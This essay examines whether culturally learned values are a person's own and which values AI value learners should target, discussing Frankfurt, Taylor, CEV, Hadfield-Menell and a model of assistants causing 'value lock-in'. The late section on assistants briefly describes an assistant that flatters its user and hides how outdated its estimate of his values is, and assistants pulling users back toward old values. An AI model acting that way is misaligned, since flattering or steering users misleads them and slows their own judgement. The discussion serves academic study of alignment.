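Charles Taylor reaches a similar conclusion in an essay that Watson included in the collection. Taylor contrasts people who only weigh how much they want things with people who also judge some of their wants to be noble or base, brave or cowardly. Someone who eats too much might see this as a threat to his health or as a loss of dignity. If he changes from one view to the other, resisting the same cake becomes a different experience.

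Taylor denies that people simply choose the standards behind such judgements. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man in occupied France who had to choose between staying with his ailing mother and joining the Resistance. Sartre thought that only a choice without grounds could settle the matter. Taylor replies that the young man faces a dilemma only because both duties already bind him. If choosing created the duties, he could escape the dilemma by declaring that one of them no longer counted.

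The herder shows how deep such standards can go. He hates his wish for revenge, but still thinks of himself as a coward when he lets an insult pass. To lose the wish completely, he would have to change what he means by courage. By contrast, the fisherwoman could start eating eel and remain much the same person.

This view weakens but doesn't remove the complaint that culture forced a value on someone. A girl of seven may have few settled principles, yet she plainly wants the pain in her feet to stop. Adults also acquire norms, for instance when they join a religion or an army, and they already have values of their own by then. A standard can also be part of someone and still be mistaken. Taylor thinks people can deceive themselves about what matters to them, so it always makes sense to reconsider.

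The table gives the likely verdict of each test, given what we know about the four people.

| Test | Meat sharing | Revenge for insults | Foot-binding | Eel taboo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person accept being moved by it? (Frankfurt) | Yes, gladly | No | Yes | Yes, by default |
| Does the person judge it worth doing? (Watson) | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Would the person accept how they learned it? (Christman) | Probably | No | Unclear, since she may never have been free to question it | Probably |
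| Did it form because there was no alternative? (Elster) | No | Perhaps | Probably | No |
| Does the person have the standing to refuse? (constitutive accounts) | Yes, if hunters are equals | Doubtful, if refusing costs him his cattle | No | Yes, if women may question the taboo |
| Is it part of how the person judges themselves? (Taylor) | Yes | Yes, though he fights it | Yes, if it is part of being a good mother | Hardly |

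The hunter does well on every test, although his value came from his culture and the number four is arbitrary. The mother's result depends on which test one trusts. Even if her admiration for small feet is entirely her own, that doesn't entitle her to bind someone else's feet, even her daughter's.

### The regress of endorsement

The hunter's good results may still look suspicious. He approves of giving because he admires generosity and despises greed, but he learned both attitudes from the neighbours who taught him to give. If his approval makes the value his, we still have to explain what makes him the owner of that approval. Richard Holton raises the same difficulty for Frankfurt in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, since someone could implant a second-order desire as easily as a first-order one. Any further standard supporting that desire could also have been implanted.

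Frankfurt believes justification has to end in what people cannot help caring about. Something is important only if it makes an important difference, so a person must already care about something before he can work out what else should matter to him. Everyone cares about staying alive and healthy, having some contact with others and avoiding endless boredom. Frankfurt says these concerns belong to human nature and don't come from "cultural habit".

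These concerns may explain why the hunter cares about good relations with his neighbours, but they are too general to settle whether he should leave meat in the dark. A value also doesn't become more his own because it came from his genes. But Frankfurt's theory doesn't require every stopping point to be innate. He holds that love can have any cause and that people can love a tradition, so a hunter who can't help loving his camp's custom has also reached a stopping point. Unfortunately, the same reasoning applies to a fanatic who can't help loving his cause.

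Like Stanovich, Watson thinks that people can judge some of their ends only by their other ends, and this suggests a better answer. Someone who rejected all their values at once would have nothing left to judge them by. So no one could meet the demand for a standard independent of culture and genes.

People can still criticize what they have learned, because cultures rarely teach a single consistent lesson. The Chinese who bound their daughters' feet also had a strict Confucian norm against mutilating the body. According to Mackie, campaigners against foot-binding explained its disadvantages in Chinese cultural terms. They didn't have to wait for parents to acquire a different culture. People can also apply a standard to those who taught it to them. A boy who learns from his uncles to despise cruelty may later notice that they are cruel.

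This answer works less well when someone has arranged for all of a person's standards to agree. For example, elders in a camp might teach children a taboo, along with the beliefs that doubting it is shameful and that outsiders who doubt it are liars. A woman raised there might feel no conflict and, looking back, approve of her upbringing. Christman would say that the training kept her from reflecting properly. But every upbringing makes some thoughts easier than others, and it is hard to say exactly when teaching starts to obstruct reflection.

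The difference is probably one of degree. A value is more a person's own the more it can change in response to what they learn and to the other things they care about. The hunter keeps the meat when his children are hungry, and he might give less if he found that his gifts were making a neighbour ill. The woman from the strict camp has learned to dismiss anything that could change her mind. The same problem affects proposals to have machines serve the values people would hold after reflection, because after reflecting she would mostly give the answers the elders taught her.

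## Which values a learner should be pointed at

A value learner might correctly infer that the hunter values giving four portions for its own sake and that the mother admires small, bound feet. Its engineers would still have to decide how it should respond to these values. It could help with both, ignore both, or act on what the two people would want if they knew more. Proposals for what a machine should learn differ mainly in how much of culture's contribution to human motives they keep.

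### Starting with what evolution supplied

Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, informally divided human values into mammalian values, human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural history. Mammalian values are motives such as attachment, playfulness, anger and territoriality, which people share with many other animals. Sarma and Hay suggested that a value learner should begin by assuming that people have these motives, then refine this assumption by observing them. With a good first guess, it would need fewer examples and so do less damage while learning. They thought it could learn much of the rest later, for instance by analysing literature and films, because many cultural values derive from older motives.

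They also hoped that a capable machine could find agreement where cultures seem to conflict. For example, one friend may want Indian food and another Italian, but if the first really wants something spicy and the second wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit them both.

A learner of this kind might serve the mother well. It would start from her love for her daughter and the girl's pain, treat foot-binding as a way to get the girl married, and look for families willing to accept a bride with natural feet. The associations whose members pledged to stop binding found much the same solution. The hunter is harder to satisfy, because he wants to give four portions and wouldn't get what he wants if the learner fed his neighbours some other way. Once a person values a norm for its own sake, a learner that treats it as a means to an older value will overlook part of what that person cares about.

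A more ambitious version of this idea would define human values as the preferences that evolution gave to nearly everyone, and use evolutionary psychology to identify them. This would give the learner a scientific question to work on, and the answer might also explain some human mistakes, such as eating too much sugar where it is cheap. The definition wouldn't have to settle every difference between camps. Inherited preferences might favor a well-fed camp over a starving one without favoring a custom of four portions over a custom of two, so each camp could keep its own custom.

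Evolution probably gave people some motives that nobody should want a powerful machine to promote, such as a readiness to favour their own group and fight others. Concern for all of humanity is more recent and owes a good deal to culture. A machine that discarded what culture added might discard that concern too.

The definition also brings culture back in. If people inherited a capacity to internalize norms, as Chudek and Henrich argue, then human nature includes a tendency to want whatever the local norm requires. The learner would have to study the hunter's camp to learn that its norm is four portions. The same capacity may have led the mother to admire small feet, so its being inherited can't justify keeping the hunter's norm and dropping hers.

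### Treating culture as the source

One could instead argue that culture supplies most of what people call their values. Hunger, cold and pain strongly affect what people do when food and shelter are scarce. They guide a well-fed person with a free afternoon much less, and that person often relies on ideas about what one should do. Ideas such as honesty, dignity and justice come largely from conversation, stories and books. On this view, searching for people's real values underneath their culture would be a mistake, because there isn't much there apart from a few basic drives. A machine could learn values from what people say and write, and language models already learn many of these ideas this way.

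With this approach, the machine would learn the hunter's whole norm, including both the number four and what people in his camp mean by a generous man. The approach also makes it easy to see why people's values change when they join a new group or hear a persuasive argument.

An idea can win approval just by appearing often alongside ideas that people already approve of, which is how a lot of propaganda works. A machine that learned from Chinese writing of the 1880s would probably have found many passages linking small feet with beauty and good marriages. It would also have found the Confucian norm against mutilating the body, and would have needed some way to decide between them. Counting passages would have been a poor method, because the seven-year-old girls whose feet were being bound wrote hardly any of them.

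Machines still learn some people's values better than others'. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues of language models trained on people's ratings of their answers. This training moved the models towards the opinions of liberal, richer and better-educated people, while they reflected the opinions of older and religious people less well. In a later survey of 15,000 people in five countries, people's preferences varied substantially more than the language models' responses did.

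### Taking part in local norms

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, suggested a more local approach in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018). People belong to several overlapping communities, and they behave differently at work, at home and around children. He thought a machine should adapt in the same way, and keep learning which communities it is dealing with and what each of them expects, rather than be built to match values that engineers had worked out from data about a culture. Tomašev and colleagues cite a similar argument by Leibo and others (2025) that AI systems should fit the norms of different communities rather than converge on a single standard.

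Such a machine would help the hunter give four portions in his own camp, and two if he moved to a camp where the custom was two. It might not need information about whether he had internalized the norm, which is hard to find out. But if he shares only out of fear and wants help hiding meat, the machine would have to help either him or his camp. People who take part in a community's norms usually help to enforce them, and if the machine did so too, the hunter might be watched all the time.

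In Tinghsien in 1889, when foot-binding was almost universal, the machine might have reminded mothers when to start binding. Hadfield-Menell raised a similar problem himself. He imagined a robot that goes to live with an isolated tribe, and thought it should probably respect local customs, but he didn't know where its designers should draw the line if they found one of those customs abhorrent.

He also suggested a partial answer when he pointed out that people who oppose factory farming may have the same morality as everyone else, but more information. A machine with ordinary human morality and a lot of information might therefore behave better than expected. In Tinghsien, it could have found out how foot-binding affected girls' health. It could also have asked each family in private whether they would stop if others did, and announced the totals. If most families felt trapped, this might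 have ended the practice without introducing any foreign values. It would not have worked if most families sincerely wanted to continue.

### What people would want after reflection

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a machine should act on what people would want under better conditions, whereas Frankfurt's test concerns what a person accepts now. According to LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up together for longer. It would do this for all of humanity and look for desires on which people converged. Yudkowsky published the proposal through the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, with a note that it had gone out of date within two days but was still not far off.

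The proposal sorts values by whether they would survive reflection, regardless of whether they came from genes or culture. The builders are not supposed to give the machine their own values. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes combining the possible "reflective equilibria" of the whole species and finding what has the most coherent support among them. A person is in reflective equilibrium when their principles agree with their judgements about particular cases.

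The mother might stop wanting to bind her daughter's feet if she knew that it was bad for the girl's health and that other families would also stop. Her daughter's wishes would count as well. The hunter would probably still want to share with his neighbours, but if he had grown up with people from a two-portion camp, he might no longer care about the number four. The machine might then keep the general value of sharing and drop the number, or keep a rule that people should follow local custom.

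People's desires might not converge, or might converge on different results depending on the order in which people learned things. Agreement might also have little to do with good reasons. People who grow up together copy one another, and if they are disproportionately likely to copy the majority, a custom that only 55% of them favoured at the start will tend to take over. Anyone building a machine to simulate people growing up together would have to decide how much of this influence to include. If all of it were included, the machine might treat a small initial majority as the considered judgement of humanity.

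Someone also has to decide what counts as better conditions and how to combine people's wishes. Hadfield-Menell told the Future of Life Institute that he was wary of this, because people who choose the method can indirectly impose their own morals. He would rather have machines devote equal effort to each person, and leave people, or machines arguing on their behalf, to work out how to combine their values. When the interviewer said that some agent had to choose a method, he replied that the methods societies use now developed through coordination and argument, and no single agent chose them. He is right, but powerful people have often had the most say in such arguments, and a norm that gives the elders the best meat could develop in the same way.

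### An assistant that holds its user back

People's values can also change while a machine is learning them. A machine that learned Tinghsien's values in 1889 and never updated would have been badly wrong within a generation. Tomašev and colleagues examine whether the machine itself might slow such change.

They model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each person has values V, and the assistant has an estimate of them, M. In most of their simulations V and M are each lists of 60 numbers, but a single number is enough to show how the model works. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of other people, the rules for each step are

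new M = M + λ(V − M)

new V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The first rule moves the assistant's estimate towards the user's present values at speed λ. In the second rule, α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its estimate. E stands for the values that would serve the user best in present circumstances, and w is how fast the user learns them from experience.

Suppose the hunter believes in giving four portions, and his assistant's estimate is also four. Then people in his camp learn to dry meat, and a custom of two portions would now serve them better, so E drops to 2. With w = 0.05, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the first two steps are:

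Step 1: V = 4 + 0.5 × (4 − 4) + 0.05 × (2 − 4) = 3.9, and M stays at 4.

Step 2: V = 3.9 + 0.5 × (4 − 3.9) + 0.05 × (2 − 3.9) = 3.855, and M falls to 3.99.

In the second step, experience alone would have moved him by 0.095, but his assistant pulled him back by 0.05 because it was still following the values he held a moment earlier, not because it disagreed with him.

If E moves steadily instead of jumping once, the user ends up a fixed number of steps behind it:

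lag = (1 + α/λ)/w

The table continues the example for different assistants. The second row uses the default settings of Tomašev and colleagues.

| Assistant | V after 20 steps | V after 60 steps | V after 120 steps | Lag behind steady change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 20 steps |
| Weak pull, slow learning (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1) | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 40 steps |
| Strong pull, slow learning (α = 0.5, λ = 0.1) | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 120 steps |
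| Strong pull, fast learning (α = 0.5, λ = 0.5) | 3.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 40 steps |

Tomašev and colleagues call the danger "value lock-in". In their simulations of sudden changes, recovery took much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In one run, a large change came at step 30 of 150. People with weakly aligned assistants (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those with strongly aligned ones (α = 0.5) were still badly adapted at the end. But they also prove that the effect of a single shock always fades if all the settings are positive, so in the basic model lock-in after a shock delays recovery but doesn't prevent it. In the example, the hunter with the strongly pulling, slow-learning assistant still has 37% of the distance to go after 120 steps, but he will eventually cover it.

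A delay could last longer if people didn't notice it. In the model, people use their assistant less when its estimate differs from their own values, but not when both differ from what would serve them best. The hunter's values and his assistant's estimate could therefore both become outdated without him trusting it less. An assistant that flattered him would make this worse by hiding how outdated its estimate was.

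The delay can also slow change across a whole society, because people's values help determine what their circumstances reward. Tomašev and colleagues let E move towards the population's average values. If this pull is as strong as people's own learning, a society without assistants changes at half the speed at which outside conditions push it. The fraction falls to a third with the default assistants, and to a seventh with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1.

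The model also has implications for machines that are supposed to respect local norms. Two camps that never meet might have different customs, one of giving four portions and the other of giving two, but use assistants from the same developer, which favours three. If each assistant's estimate moves towards the developer's number as fast as towards the user's, people in the two camps end up at 3.5 and 2.5 at the default settings. In another version of the model, people belong to several communities, and a hunter who spent equal time in both camps would come to value giving three portions, which would suit neither camp. A real person could give four in one camp and two in the other, as Hadfield-Menell's proposal assumes, so the model may exaggerate how much machines would make communities alike.

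How much this matters depends on how large α is in practice. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems changed people's opinions. In one, short conversations with an AI system reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But that system argued against what people already believed, whereas the model requires assistants to pull people back towards what they used to value. Persuasion experiments don't show how often that happens.

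Tomašev and colleagues' solution is an assistant that pulls less when its user's values are far from E and updates its estimate faster. If it only pulls less, its old estimate can pull the user back later. However, the assistant would need to know E, or at least have some evidence of it. An assistant that already knew which values would serve the hunter best would have solved much of the problem that value learning was meant to solve.

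### Norms that drift

Tomašev and colleagues worry that machines will keep people's values from adapting to their circumstances. The economist Robin Hanson thinks many norms have already stopped adapting, for reasons unrelated to machines. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that cultural evolution keeps norms adaptive only if cultures vary enough, and selection among them is strong enough, to offset random drift and changes in the environment. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, and neighbours quickly replaced those whose norms served them badly in war, famine or disease. Since then these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into something like a single culture among the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die out, and their environment changes quickly, with the world economy doubling in less than 20 years.

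Hanson accepts that technology and business practices still improve quickly, because people can try a new one by themselves and drop it if it fails. It is harder to depart alone from a norm about marriage or about what deserves respect, so he thinks such norms depend on selection between groups. In *Cultural Network Structure*, he adds that the number of cultures matters less than whether people interact with and copy others mostly within their own cluster. A costly norm can spread through competition between groups when F_ST × b > c, where b is the norm's benefit and c is its cost. The benefit must therefore be more than 2.8 times the cost if F_ST is 0.36, and more than 20 times the cost if groups mix until F_ST is 0.05.

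According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, Hanson's main evidence is the fall in birth rates, which he sees as a sign that the dominant culture is becoming less adaptive. He expects the world's population and economy to shrink eventually. Small religious groups such as the Amish, who double in number about every 20 years, would then take over within a few centuries. At that rate a group would grow about 33,000-fold in 300 years, but nearly all its children would have to stay.

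A commenter on *Cultural Network Structure* doubts that most scholars of cultural evolution give group selection as large a role as Hanson does. The New Guinea estimate also suggests that selection through the break-up of groups always took many centuries to spread a useful norm. If so, one or two centuries of weaker selection might not have done much harm yet.

Foot-binding fits Hanson's account badly. Despite the harm it did, it lasted for centuries under the conditions he considers healthy for cultural evolution. It then disappeared from places like Tinghsien within a generation, perhaps with help from the kind of campaigners Hanson blames for much of today's drift. He could reply that binding never weakened Chinese society enough for rivals without the custom to replace it. But then a norm can be adaptive, or close enough to survive, and still be terrible for the people who live under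 it.

Hanson argues that even people who don't care whether their norms are adaptive need norms that last if they want to achieve something through their descendants, because maladaptive lineages disappear. This is a good reason for a machine to warn people when their norms threaten their future. It isn't a reason for the machine to pursue the culture's survival for its own sake, which would mean treating the hunter and the mother as means to that end. People also couldn't escape drift just by leaving norms to machines. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson sees no reason to expect digital minds to drift at very different rates than people do if they inherit people's mixture of reluctance to change and admiration for activists, though humans might impose strong controls on them.

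If Hanson is right about drift, an assistant that slows changes in people's values could be useful. Suppose fashion is moving the hunter's camp away from a sharing norm that still serves it well, by 0.06 portions per step, and people learn nothing from the results. In the equations of Tomašev and colleagues, an assistant divides the speed of this drift by 1 + α/λ, the same factor by which it multiplies the lag behind useful change. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, the factor is 6, so the norm would eventually decline by only 0.01 portions per step. But in Tinghsien, the same assistants would have left mothers' values six times as far behind a steady change in what was good for their daughters. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish harmful changes from adaptive ones. An assistant can't tell from M and V alone which kind of change is happening, so a designer who sets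 α is also deciding how far to trust the direction people's values are moving.
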